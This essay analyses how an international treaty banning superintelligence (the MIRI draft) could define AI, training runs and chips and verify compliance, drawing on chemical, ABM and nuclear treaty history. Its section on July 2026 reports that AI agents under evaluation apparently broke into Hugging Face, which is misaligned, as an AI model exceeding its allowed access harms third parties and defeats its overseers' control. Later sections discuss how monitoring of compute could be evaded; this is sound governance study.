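A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a judge decides what a standard requires afterwards, such as whether someone's speed was reasonable. The amount of detail is a separate question, as Kaplow repeats in *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012). A ban on training above 10^24 FLOP is a simple rule, while the MIRI draft's definition of a chip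 cluster, with its limits on speed, memory and bandwidth, is a complicated one.

Rules usually take more work to write than standards, because lawmakers have to work out the right answer in advance. Standards take more work to use, because people have to guess what a judge would decide, and then the judge has to decide it. People are also more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it requires.

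A rule is worth writing if people use it enough before it goes out of date. Suppose a precise definition takes experts 1,000 hours longer to write than a vague one, but saves 10 hours of argument each time an inspector applies it. It saves as much time as it took after 100 cases, or two years at 50 cases a year. If new training methods make the definition useless after one year, the vague one would have taken less work overall. Drafting early makes this worse, because the definition starts going out of date before anyone applies it.

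Thousands of students, hobbyists and start-ups train small models and need to know whether they are allowed to without hiring a lawyer, so a simple numerical limit suits them. Few organisations train the largest models, so officials can judge those one at a time. The MIRI draft roughly follows this split, and its inspectors rule on the larger runs before they start. This timing matters because a ruling made after a catastrophe would come too late to prevent it.

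Standards also need a judge to apply them to past conduct. Kaplow's analysis includes one, but two rival powers may not accept the same judge. If they don't, each government will read a vague term in whatever way suits it.

### The definitions in the MIRI draft

The definition of AI in the MIRI draft should last because it doesn't mention neural networks or chips. It covers any computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning, learning or action in physical, social or cyber settings. Scher and colleagues adapted it from a whistleblower bill by the US senator Chuck Grassley. They kept it broad because a ban on machine learning alone might encourage researchers to develop other kinds of AI that it didn't cover. They concede that the definition may be too broad, since it could include spellcheckers.

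The draft defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Because this definition describes an ability, new methods won't make it obsolete, but nobody can safely test whether a system meets it. Miotti's 2023 treaty uses a lower threshold, AI that exceeds human-level performance in most or all domains. That would be easier to test, though the parties could argue for years about which domains count.

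The definition of a training run depends much more on current methods than the definition of AI does. It covers any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters by "gradient-based or other search/learning methods", such as pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The words "or other" allow for new ways of adjusting parameters, but the draft describes parameters as the settings that govern how information passes through a neural network. A powerful system without a neural network would therefore count as AI, but building it might not count as a training run.

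Developers can also improve a system without changing its parameters, by writing better prompts, giving the model tools, letting it keep notes to read later, or setting many copies to work together. The draft's definition of frontier methods explicitly excludes prompting and anything else that doesn't change a trained model's parameters. This exclusion made sense in 2025, because a treaty that regulated prompts would have affected almost every use of AI. Miotti's treaty at least lists the discovery of new prompting techniques as a reason why dangerous AI will need less computation over time.

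Post-training means any training run after a model's pre-training, apart from the further training of older models. This assumes that early and later training are separate stages, but a model that kept learning from its daily work would blur them. It would also expose a gap in the definitions, because the limit applies to each post-training run and there is no rule for adding up several runs on the same model. A hundred runs of 9×10^21 FLOP, none of which would need permission, would together use nine times the post-training limit. Article VIII forbids research into training methods designed to evade the thresholds, so another party could object, but a sentence about adding up runs would be simpler.

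The hardware definitions combine lasting wording with examples that will become outdated. An advanced chip is one made with a manufacturing process at least as advanced as "28 nanometer", which includes every improved version of today's chips. The definition of a chip cluster lists products on sale in 2025. The outdated names will do little harm because the computing limit applies whether or not a product is listed.

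Chips that compute in other ways could cause more trouble. Analogue chips, for example, do arithmetic with physical quantities such as voltages and need not perform floating-point operations. Their "equivalent operations" would still count under the draft, but somebody would have to decide what those are.

An undated version of the same draft, If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website for a 2025 book about superintelligence. The two versions are from the same period but differ in what they define. The web version measures a cluster only by computing speed, whereas the MIRI draft adds a memory limit to make it harder to spread a forbidden run over many small clusters. The web version also doesn't define the list of approved training techniques.

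### The presumption and the approved techniques

A ban on aiming at superintelligence would normally require proof of a developer's intent. The MIRI draft avoids this by requiring the parties to assume that AI development is aimed at superintelligence if it exceeds the Article IV training limits without the technical body's authorisation. A developer therefore can't defend itself by claiming a different goal, such as better translation. The technical body can make exceptions for activities it considers safe, such as work on self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

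The presumption makes the consequences of a badly chosen number much more serious. Article XII lets parties take protective actions against anyone whose activities are aimed at superintelligence in breach of the agreement. These actions can include sabotage and military strikes, but they must be necessary and proportionate, with force as a last resort. Under the presumption, a run of 1.1×10^24 FLOP counts as an attempt to build superintelligence even if its developer had no such aim, while a run just under the limit that uses a far better method doesn't trigger the presumption.

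The draft's list of approved techniques, the AI Technique Whitelist, handles new methods better. Monitored runs may use only techniques on the list, so a new one is forbidden until the technical body approves it. A list of banned techniques would permit every new technique until somebody noticed it. If the whitelist falls behind, it becomes too strict, which is the safer mistake for a treaty of this kind.

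Nobody has written the list of permitted techniques yet. If someone had written it in 2025, negotiators would have to decide which of the techniques invented since then to add, and each addition would make permitted runs more powerful. The list also wouldn't apply to training runs below 10^22 FLOP or to improvements made without training.

Scher and colleagues admit the largest gap in their draft agreement. If a new approach to AI needed far fewer AI chips than deep learning, the method behind today's models, the agreement "would likely need to be updated" and could become much harder to enforce. The draft prepares for this by letting the parties restrict research in any branch of AI, including systems modelled on the brain and older methods based on hand-written logic. But these restrictions would be difficult to enforce, because a few researchers with ordinary computers might be able to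 develop such an approach, in which case inspectors would learn very little from supervising chip clusters.

### A test case from July 2026

OpenAI concluded that AI agents it was evaluating had probably broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in July 2026. An agent is a model that can take actions, such as running commands on a computer. The MIRI draft is about training, and an evaluation normally runs a model without changing its parameters. The table assumes that the agreement was in force and that the model already existed when the agreement took effect.

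| Part of the MIRI draft | Would it have applied? |
|---|---|
| Training limits (Article IV) | No, unless the agents' work was also being used to train the model |
| Presumption of aiming at superintelligence (Article II) | No, because it depends on a breach of the training limits |
| "Dangerous AI activities" (Article II) | Probably not, because the activity must raise the risk of someone creating superintelligence |
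| Supervision of chips (Articles V and VII) | Yes, for the data centre, but inspectors would be looking for forbidden training |
| Limits on research (Article VIII) | No, if the evaluation only measured what the model could do |
| Raising a concern (Article XI) | Yes, and the other government would have five days to clarify |
| Protective actions (Article XII) | No, because nobody was trying to build superintelligence in breach of the limits |
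| Tests by the technical body (Article XIII) | Only if the model had since gone through declared training under the agreement |

So the agreement would mainly have let China ask the United States for an explanation. That is useful, but an inspector could have watched the data centre throughout without finding anything to report.

The result would be different if the agreement had taken effect before OpenAI trained the model. OpenAI's leading models of 2026 almost certainly needed more than 10^24 FLOP, so the ban would have stopped the company from building such a model.

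Miotti's treaty would have covered the incident, though by accident. It prohibits the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of any AI system above its threshold, so running the model would have been a breach whether or not it attacked anyone. It would also have required each state to have a tested plan for stopping a dangerous model from spreading, for instance by cutting off access to it. But the treaty would also prohibit the models that hundreds of millions of people already use, and governments are unlikely to accept that in a treaty meant to stop the next generation of models.

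The Conditional AI Safety Treaty fits the incident best of the three. Its audits include a developer's security, so auditors could have examined how OpenAI confined its agents before the test, but only if the audits reached models still in internal testing. Scholefield and colleagues found that other proposals generally set a training threshold and regulate the AI above it. Such a rule can cover what a company does with a model after training only if the drafters include those duties.

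### How the chemical weapons ban covers new poisons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, had a similar problem. Chemists can always invent new poisons, so weapon-makers could have evaded a list of banned substances by using ones that weren't on it. The drafters therefore banned chemicals by intended use, an approach known as the general purpose criterion.

Article II of the Convention defines a toxic chemical broadly, as any chemical whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. Toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them count as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", and this exception applies only if their types and quantities are consistent with those purposes.

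The Convention's permitted purposes, as reproduced by India's national authority, the NACWC, are peaceful uses such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals; military uses that don't rely on poisoning people; and law enforcement, including riot control.

An inspector who finds an unfamiliar chemical can therefore ask whether it is toxic, what its owner wants it for, and whether the kind and amount make sense for that purpose. A laboratory might need a few grams of a nerve agent to test gas masks, but several tonnes in artillery shells have no legitimate purpose, whatever the owner claims.

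The Convention also has lists, called Schedules, but inspectors use them to decide which chemicals need declarations and routine checks. The Annex on Chemicals, in the Federation of American Scientists' copy, states that the Schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". In 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent that wasn't on the Schedules, but the Convention already banned it as a chemical weapon. The parties added Novichok agents to the Schedules the following year.

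The criterion still leaves room for argument. In 2002, Russian forces pumped an incapacitating gas into a Moscow theatre to end a hostage crisis, and more than a hundred hostages died. The dispute over whether "law enforcement" covered such a gas lasted until 2021, when the Convention's members decided, by 85 votes to 10 with 33 abstentions, that using chemicals of this type as an aerosol was not a legitimate law enforcement purpose. Settling that one term took nineteen years, even though the treaty's definition hadn't gone out of date.

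### "Other physical principles" in the ABM Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union tried a different solution in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted defences against long-range missiles. Article II described an ABM system as one that counters missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Article V banned developing, testing or deploying systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Each country could keep a small number of fixed defences on land.

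The negotiators knew that lasers or other devices might one day replace interceptors and radars. They addressed this in Agreed Statement D, one of several notes attached to the treaty. In the text published by the Federation of American Scientists, the statement concerns future systems "based on other physical principles" whose components could substitute for the existing kinds. According to NTI, a nuclear policy organisation, the two countries would have to discuss specific limits on such systems in the Standing Consultative Commission, their joint body for treaty questions.

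In 1983 President Reagan started the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to develop missile defences that could include lasers in space. On 6 October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, suggested in a television interview that the ABM Treaty allowed the United States to develop and test systems based on new physical principles, even in space. The next day Paul Nitze warned McFarlane, in a *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State*, that the government had until then told Congress and its allies that the Article V prohibitions also applied to such systems.

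A serious legal argument supported the broad reading. *ABM Treaty Interpretation* (1987), a paper in the CIA's archive, argues that Agreed Statement D would be superfluous if Article II already included future technologies. On this view, the main articles covered only interceptors, launchers and radars, and new devices came under Agreed Statement D alone, which didn't forbid testing them.

Supporters of the narrow reading could answer that "currently" would be an odd word in a definition limited to the technology of 1972. On their reading, Article V would prohibit space lasers along with every other space-based defence. Agreed Statement D would still have a purpose, because it dealt with new devices at fixed sites on land, which a country could test but couldn't deploy without an agreement. This seems the better reading, and it also matches what the American government had been telling Congress.

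The Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact* describes the hostile reaction. The Soviet government said that the American programme would violate the treaty if carried out. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator of 1972, complained that the new interpretation would gut the treaty, and many European members of NATO objected. Later that October George Shultz, the Secretary of State, announced that the United States would keep to the narrow reading in practice, though it considered the broad one fully justified.

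The argument then turned to what counted as a "component". According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Nitze and John Rhinelander, who had both worked on the original negotiations, agreed about fifteen years later that this was the central issue. Nitze had discussed a practical solution with the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, which was to list the new technologies, such as lasers and particle beams, and set a threshold for each, above which a device would count as a component. The treaty already set a similar limit for radars, at three million watt-square-metres (power multiplied by antenna area).

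Some American officials wanted to read the treaty more loosely. Another State Department document describes attempts to classify a launcher as new technology because it carried a new kind of sensor, and a suggestion to adopt an interpretation "broader than the broad interpretation". No court settled the dispute, and the United States left the treaty in 2002.

Agreed Statement D shows that foreseeing a new technology isn't enough. The negotiators named the problem and a place to discuss it, but they didn't make it clear enough what each side could develop and test before the two sides reached a further agreement. The side with the new technology had an incentive to choose the reading that let it continue. Under an AI agreement, a country that found a way to build powerful systems without large training runs would have the same incentive.

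### Why a purpose test suits poisons better than AI

The general purpose criterion has aged better than the ABM Treaty's definitions, but a treaty modeled on it that banned AI "except for peaceful purposes" would allow nearly everything its drafters fear.

The first weakness of the comparison with chemicals is that a chemical's intended use usually leaves physical traces, while the type and size of a general-purpose AI model reveal little about how people will use it. Someone who wants chlorine for cleaning water buys different equipment from someone who wants to fill shells with it. An AI model can tutor a child and help a criminal break into a bank with the same parameters, on the same chips.

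The second, more fundamental weakness is that AI can cause harm nobody intends. Chemical weapons are dangerous because somebody intends to hurt people with them, but Scher and colleagues fear that a well-intentioned developer will build a superintelligence by accident. Their draft therefore also prohibits activities that "materially advance" towards it. OpenAI wasn't trying to attack Hugging Face in July 2026 either, and its lawyers could truthfully have said that the purpose of the exercise was evaluation, which sounds like research.

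The best reply is to copy the other half of the Convention's criterion, which requires types and quantities to be consistent with the permitted purpose and so doesn't rely on what the owner says. Inspectors could apply that test to AI. A developer who declares a program for reading X-rays should need medical images, a modest amount of computation and a model that can't do much else. If the training data turns out to be most of the internet, the declared purpose is false or incomplete. The MIRI draft already gives the technical body access to the code and data of monitored runs, and it doesn't restrict research on particular applications if that research doesn't advance general abilities.

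That reply works for specialised AI but not for the general assistants that earn companies most of their money. Governments will want "general assistance" on the list of permitted purposes, and almost any training run would fit that purpose. For general-purpose systems, an agreement would still need a limit on computation or ability. The purpose test can determine who qualifies for an exception to that limit, which is a smaller role than it has for chemicals.

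### A procedure for drafting the definitions

Drafters should begin with a sentence on what the agreement is meant to prevent, without naming a particular technology. "To prevent the creation of AI systems that people cannot control" would work for a text like MIRI's. If two governments later disagree over a definition, they can at least ask which reading fits that purpose. Statements of purpose are weak protection by themselves, since both sides in the ABM dispute thought they were defending the treaty's real meaning, but they take very little effort to write and last for decades.

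Next comes a broad definition of what the parties will control. Adapting the Convention's wording to AI might give this:

> This agreement covers general-purpose AI systems and any means of making one or substantially increasing its abilities, except those for permitted purposes, as long as their scale, data, methods and safeguards are consistent with those purposes.

The phrase "any means" would cover new kinds of AI and improvements that don't change the parameters. The word "safeguards" would have mattered in July 2026. Testing could be a permitted purpose, but a test that lets agents into other people's computers no longer has the safeguards that testing requires. The definition is too vague for a student to follow, and people would often argue about "substantially", so they would need other text to consult as well.

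The third step is to attach a list of examples that the parties can update, with numbers where they help. The list could name pre-training, reinforcement learning and long-running groups of agents as controlled activities, each with its own threshold, much as Nitze and Velikhov wanted to do with lasers and particle beams. It could also name activities that need no permission, such as ordinary use of an approved model and training below a stated size. Ordinary developers would read the list and ignore the definition. As in the Chemical Weapons Convention, the agreement should state that the list doesn't define the ban, so that an outdated list doesn't create a loophole.

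Finally, the agreement has to specify who decides doubtful cases, how quickly, and what happens until they do. The MIRI draft assigns a division to answer questions about restricted research, but it assigns nobody to answer questions about the meaning of "training run". The director's emergency powers don't cover that definition, and any lasting change needs the agreement of both Washington and Beijing, so either can block a change that would close a gap it benefits from.

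If there was no consensus after 24 hours, the web version of the draft would let a majority of a fifteen-member council decide. That would close a loophole faster, but neither superpower is likely to let other countries outvote it on a question like this. A more realistic solution is to keep the veto and change what happens when the two sides disagree. New ways of making systems more capable would stay forbidden until both sides agreed to allow them, as with the list of approved techniques. New uses of existing models could continue for a fixed period, perhaps thirty days, while the technical body examined them, unless they had already caused harm.

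This would hold up some harmless work, and a government could raise doubts just to delay a competitor. Requiring the technical body to publish its opinion, with reasons, by a deadline would make this tactic more embarrassing but wouldn't prevent it. The ABM negotiators left it open to argument what was allowed in the interim, and thirteen years later the United States, which was pursuing the new technology, argued that it was free to go ahead.

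## Writing verification clauses before the methods are settled

A limit on training does little for a government that can't check whether its rival obeys it. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would have to find existing AI chips, track new ones as factories make them, and determine whether monitored chips are training a new model or running an old one. The draft gives each of these jobs its own article and leaves most of the methods to the technical body. That flexibility helps, but each article still depends on facts about the AI industry in 2025, which can change during the waiting period.

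### Finding the chips that already exist

Article V gives the parties 120 days to find every chip cluster above the 16-H100 limit, put it in a declared facility and hand over a register of the chips. This is feasible for large data centres because they are hard to hide. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, and the power lines show up in satellite images. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about sites with 1,000.

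The largest sites are still easy to see. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, reports that frontier developers were already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips by early 2025. But there are many more chips to find than there used to be. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China, despite American export controls.

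A thousand H100s could complete a forbidden run in twelve days. That is only 1% of the lowest estimate of how many chips have been smuggled, and inspectors might not find them. Smugglers hid the smuggled chips from American officials rather than from Beijing, so the Chinese government may know where many of them are. But American inspectors couldn't use sales records to check whether China had declared them all.

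A long wait makes the 120-day register harder to trust. In 2025, Scher and colleagues doubted that any large secret government facilities existed, but warned that this might change once governments recognised what superintelligence could mean for international politics.

Better chips also bring more sites under the rule, even if nobody lowers the limit to keep up with better algorithms. The rule covers any cluster that exceeds the computing speed of 16 H100s or their combined memory of 1,280 gigabytes. A standard server with eight of NVIDIA's newer B200 chips has 1,440 gigabytes, so a university that owns just one would have to put it in a monitored facility.

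### Tracking new chips

Article VI requires inspectors to follow each new AI chip from the factory to a declared facility. Scher and colleagues consider this practical because so few companies can make the parts. TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. It makes most of its processors for AI chips on a type of production line that probably only two or three plants have. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor.

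China is the main exception. Huawei designs AI chips called Ascend, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC can make them without ASML's most advanced machines. Scher and colleagues mention China's emerging supply chain and list Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend chips, as an example of a covered cluster. They still think monitoring is feasible, and if China joined the agreement, inspectors could enter its factories. But if Chinese companies learn to make every part at home, monitors will no longer be able to tell from foreign suppliers' sales how many chips China is producing.

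The wording of Article VI should survive this. The draft's 28-nanometre definition covers Chinese AI chips as well as TSMC's, and the article requires production to stop wherever inspectors can't track the chips. The unwritten annexes, which would list the factories and equipment to monitor, are more likely to become outdated. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with high-bandwidth memory and ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, and note that inspectors can recognise current AI chips partly by their large amount of this memory. But the American company Groq has already designed an AI chip without any, using an older 14-nanometre process, and an annex based only on NVIDIA's products would miss it.

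### Telling training from inference

Once inspectors know where the chips are, Article VII requires continuous checks on what they are doing. One method is to limit the speed of the links between machines. In ordinary training, many machines work on the same model and must combine their corrections after every step, and each step takes only seconds. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, so at 16 bits each, a full set of corrections is about 1.3 terabytes. Sending it over a link of 25 gigabits per second would take seven minutes. A machine answering questions sends out only text, which needs almost no capacity. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest using slow cables to allow inference but not training, though they say this applies to "the algorithms of 2025".

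Developers can already train some models over slow links. In November 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect finished training INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 14 machines spread over three continents. The machines, each with eight H100s, exchanged compressed corrections only about once every hundred steps. Spread over a hundred steps, the seven minutes in the DeepSeek example would become about four seconds per step.

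By the usual estimate (six operations per parameter for each token of training text), INTELLECT-1 took about 6×10^22 FLOP. That is six times the threshold above which the MIRI draft requires permission, but only about a seventeenth of the threshold for a ban. Each machine was within the 16-chip limit, but together they would legally count as one cluster, which the draft defines as chips that share a site, have links faster than 25 gigabits per second or work together on a task. Inspectors would still have to find 14 ordinary server rooms and discover that the machines in them were working together. The draft would ban research into this kind of training, but only after governments adopt the agreement.

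Reinforcement learning also blurs the distinction between training and inference that inspectors are looking for. Much of the computation goes into having the model attempt problems, which is inference, and a smaller group of machines then uses the results to adjust the parameters. The machines making the attempts can be far from that group and need only slow links to it. An inspector might see a hall full of chips doing permitted inference and not know that another building was using the output for training.

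Slow cables would also hinder permitted work. In 8-bit form, DeepSeek-V3 needs about 671 gigabytes, slightly more than the 640 gigabytes of GPU memory in a server with eight H100s. Running it at full size on such servers therefore requires a fast link between two of them.

Inference may be the larger problem. Scher and colleagues considered it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work, such as helping to design a superintelligence. They could set aside the harder task because the models of August 2025 didn't seem capable enough to advance such research substantially. If AI now helps design OpenAI's models, as the company's chief scientist says, a data centre could obey every training rule in the draft while its models worked out how to build their successors.

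### What the 2025 reports considered possible

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that declared work took place as described, that it followed the rules, that declared data centres did no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. A violator will exploit whichever task inspectors do worst. If inspectors have a 90% chance of catching a violation in three of the tasks but a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre, the violator will build a hidden data centre, and the chance of detection will be about 30%.

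The report proposes six layers of checks, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Chips keep signed records of the work they do | Existing features are probably too easy to break |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest version needs redesigned hardware |
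| Power meters and other sensors | Trusted computers rerun parts of the declared work and check that it explains the chips' activity | Needs new sensors, software and secure computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations privately to inspectors | Usable with little preparation |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what employees tell them | Usable with little preparation |
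| National intelligence | Each government spies on the other, as it already does | Available now, but hard for other countries to check |

Governments could rely on people to reveal violations now, while the technical methods would need years of work. Large AI projects involve many people who might talk. Google's report on its Gemini models lists 1,254 contributors, and OpenAI's on GPT-4 lists 287. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how reliable this approach is, because a government could use a small, carefully chosen team and watch it closely. They also expect AI to reduce the number of people a project needs. A whistleblower clause that suits the AI companies of 2025 may be much weaker once AI does most of the engineering.

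Security features in existing chips seem unlikely to be reliable enough for verification. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security component, and many hardware flaws cannot be fixed after manufacture. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate devices attached to the chips are easier to change, but close monitoring might require making and installing millions of them, one for every chip.

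All of this assumes activities well above the MIRI draft's thresholds. Baker and colleagues limit their study to thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months at 40% of full speed would perform 4×10^24 FLOP, which is four times the level the draft bans and 400 times the level at which it requires permission. Smaller runs could fall within the margin of error. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, sensors that can't account for 1% of the computing could miss a forbidden run every twelve days. The methods in the report could suit a treaty that supervises the largest models, but they may not be precise enough for MIRI's.

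*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from Oxford, assesses five families of possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions. It concludes that governments could still verify many agreements. Verifying some would require only existing technology, while verifying others would require research, new infrastructure and political will.

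#### What a rival might accept

Both reports treat protecting secrets as a condition for agreement. The Oxford report, by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes an ideal scheme as one that proves compliance while keeping both sides' most important secrets safe. China objects to inspections that expose its models, and American companies would object too.

Baker and colleagues suggest that both governments use the same simple, publicly documented monitoring devices, perhaps jointly designed. The host country could scan them, take a random sample apart, keep them off the internet and limit how much data they send out. For tests on secret models, the inspecting side could supply and guard the computers while the host controlled what came out. The computers would release only a small result, such as pass or fail. If human auditors had to see more, some might volunteer to be physically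 isolated, an idea Baker and colleagues take from the Oxford report.

Military sites would be the hardest to open to inspectors. The MIRI draft allows sensitive facilities to rely more on automated checks and give foreign inspectors less access. Governments might refuse to sign without such an exception, but a country that wanted to cheat could use it to hide a forbidden project at one of those facilities.

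Progress since the two reports appears limited. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) still presented the new tools as something that could make AI governance credible. *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (tomsmilton) quotes an open letter of July 2026 in which more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development, so the tools were probably not ready then. Baker and colleagues counted $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for the main research programme on verification hardware, and expected another $2–10 million for hardware mechanisms more generally.

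### Chips that can take new rules

That programme concerns flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, which put part of the treaty's adaptability into the hardware. Aarne and Petrie (2025) explain in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that each AI chip would have a separate processor that could make verifiable claims about what the chip has done or will do, and could block forbidden work. A secure enclosure would protect the chip and processor, and attempts to open it would disable the device.

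The rules would be software, so the parties could change them without replacing the chips. To lower a training limit from 10^24 to 3×10^23 FLOP, for example, each agreed approver would add a cryptographic signature to the new rules, which only that approver could produce but any chip could check. The chips would reject rules without the required signatures. Each set of rules would expire, so an owner couldn't avoid a stricter version by never installing it. If the approvers couldn't agree on a replacement, the chips could fall back on a basic set that everyone had accepted at the start.

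Rivals would have to trust the device itself. They could examine an existing design together or create a new one. They could also place two processors in a row, one from each side, and shut the device down if their outputs don't match. Aarne and Petrie suggest this option might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10%.

They also propose detailed tests on one finished device in a thousand. If a country slipped 1,000 tampered devices into production, the chance that testers would pick at least one would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. With 100 tampered devices, it would be about 10%. Other checks would improve the odds of detection, but tampering with a single device could be enough to steal a powerful model.

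Updates can't help with chips that lack the device. Aarne and Petrie see stockpiles of such chips, and secret factories that make more, as ways around the system. The chips in use in 2025 would need new equipment or close supervision until they wear out, which typically takes a few years. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that secure versions would take two to five years to develop. They knew of no significant progress since, and hoped that adding the mechanisms to existing chips would take another one or two years. Counting from November 2025, the work would finish at the end of 2028 at the earliest, and perhaps not until the end of 2032.

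Even on chips with the device, new software can't repair a weak enclosure or let the processor detect something it has no means of measuring. A drafter in 2026 can write a clause that allows updateable chips, but any clause that depends on them needs a substitute for the years before they exist.

### How a verification dispute delayed a treaty for sixteen years

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a limit for the power of nuclear tests before they agreed on how to measure it. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which they signed in July 1974, capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Each country would monitor the other from abroad, mainly by measuring shock waves in the ground.

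The strength of those waves depends on the rock as well as the bomb. The old, cold rock beneath the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carries them well, while hot rock deep beneath Nevada weakens them. If American scientists applied a formula based on Nevada, a Soviet test would look larger than it was. The negotiators knew this and agreed to exchange geological data and the sizes of selected past tests. But they tied the exchange to ratification, so data that might have settled doubts about verification wasn't due until after the treaty was ratified, and the US Senate didn't approve it for sixteen years.

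Both countries said they would respect the limit anyway. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, and many seismologists replied that the government was misreading the geology. The administration also wanted a more direct method called CORRTEX, in which the shock wave crushes a cable buried near the bomb and the speed at which the cable shortens shows the size of the explosion. American officials said it was accurate to within about 30%, while distant measurements could be wrong by a factor of two, so a legal test of 150 kilotons might look like one of 300.

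In 1988 each side let the other's technicians measure an explosion at its test site. In June 1990 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed a new verification protocol that allowed on-site measurement of tests planned above 50 kilotons. The treaty entered into force that December, seven weeks after the Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test.

Verification wasn't the only cause of the delay. President Carter preferred to pursue a complete test ban, and some Reagan officials didn't want stricter limits on testing. But the dispute over verification gave reluctant officials a respectable reason to wait, even though the 150-kiloton limit hadn't changed.

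Power meters in data centres could cause a similar dispute. Inspectors need to know how much electricity a given task should use on each type of chip. American inspectors would know much less about Huawei's chips than about NVIDIA's, so they might mistake an inefficient chip's extra power use for a hidden training run. An AI agreement should therefore require the parties to exchange calibration data no later than signing, instead of waiting for ratification.

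### Nuclear safeguards after Iraq

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, the checks carried out by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In 1971 the agency's board approved a model agreement that aimed at timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material. The IAEA later defined "significant quantities" in numbers, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. Inspectors also had to state how much material they couldn't account for, with a margin of error.

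This was a good description of what inspectors had to show, but their routine access covered only agreed points in facilities that the country had declared. Iraq had such an agreement, and inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha while Iraqi scientists worked on enriching uranium for a bomb in other buildings on the same site and elsewhere. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much stronger powers from the UN Security Council found a large secret programme. One of its methods used huge magnets, a 1940s technique that most experts had considered too inefficient for anyone to use again.

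The IAEA could fix part of the problem without a new treaty. The 1971 model gave it the right to ensure that safeguards covered all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, and in 1992 the board relied on this to confirm that the agency could demand special inspections of undeclared places. North Korea refused one the following year. Inspectors could also wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material in places they were already allowed to enter.

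Wider access needed new legal authority. In 1997 the board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which requires countries to declare more of their nuclear industry and research and gives inspectors access to more places, often with 24 hours' notice. Each country has to accept it separately, and about 140 have, but Iran stopped applying its version in 2021. The broad aim of 1971 didn't need replacing, but replacing the narrow right of access took six years, and the new one still doesn't apply everywhere.

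### Naming a method or naming a result

A drafter can tell inspectors which method to use or describe what they must be able to establish. Here is a clause that names a method:

> Each party shall limit every connection between servers in a declared data centre to 25 gigabits per second. Inspectors may test the connections at any time.

A technician could check this in an afternoon, and both sides would know what to expect. But if developers learned to train large models over slow links, an operator could obey the clause while doing exactly what it was meant to prevent. Here is one that names a result:

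> Each party shall enable the other to detect, within 30 days and with a probability of at least 90%, any training run above the limit on its territory, wherever the chips are and however they are connected. Inspectors may visit any place where they reasonably suspect such a run. If the available methods cannot meet this standard at a declared site, the operator shall switch off the AI chips there until the methods can.

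This clause would survive new chips, new cables and new training methods. It also avoids the weakness of the 1971 safeguards, because access doesn't depend on what a country has declared. But the 90% detection rate is hard to prove. The parties could stage secret violations and count how many the inspectors caught. They would need at least 29 trials, with every violation caught, to be 95% confident that the true rate was at least 90%, because inspectors with a lower rate would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect score. However, people can stage only the violations they think of, and a real cheat will look for another kind. False alarms matter too, because if inspectors check 1,000 sites a month and wrongly suspect 1% of them, the two governments will have ten unfounded accusations to deal with every month.

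Article VII of the MIRI draft is closer to the result clause. Its list of methods is open-ended, and operators must power down their chips if the technical body decides that the methods can't provide "sufficient assurance", a phrase the draft doesn't define. The draft also lets either Washington or Beijing veto the technical body's decisions, so each could block an order to switch off its own data centres. A numerical threshold for assurance wouldn't remove the veto, but it would make a dishonest veto easier to recognise.

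It makes sense to use the two kinds of clause together. The legal duty would be to achieve the result, and a dated list would set out methods for operators to use in the meantime. Following the list would count as compliance unless evidence showed that the methods no longer worked.

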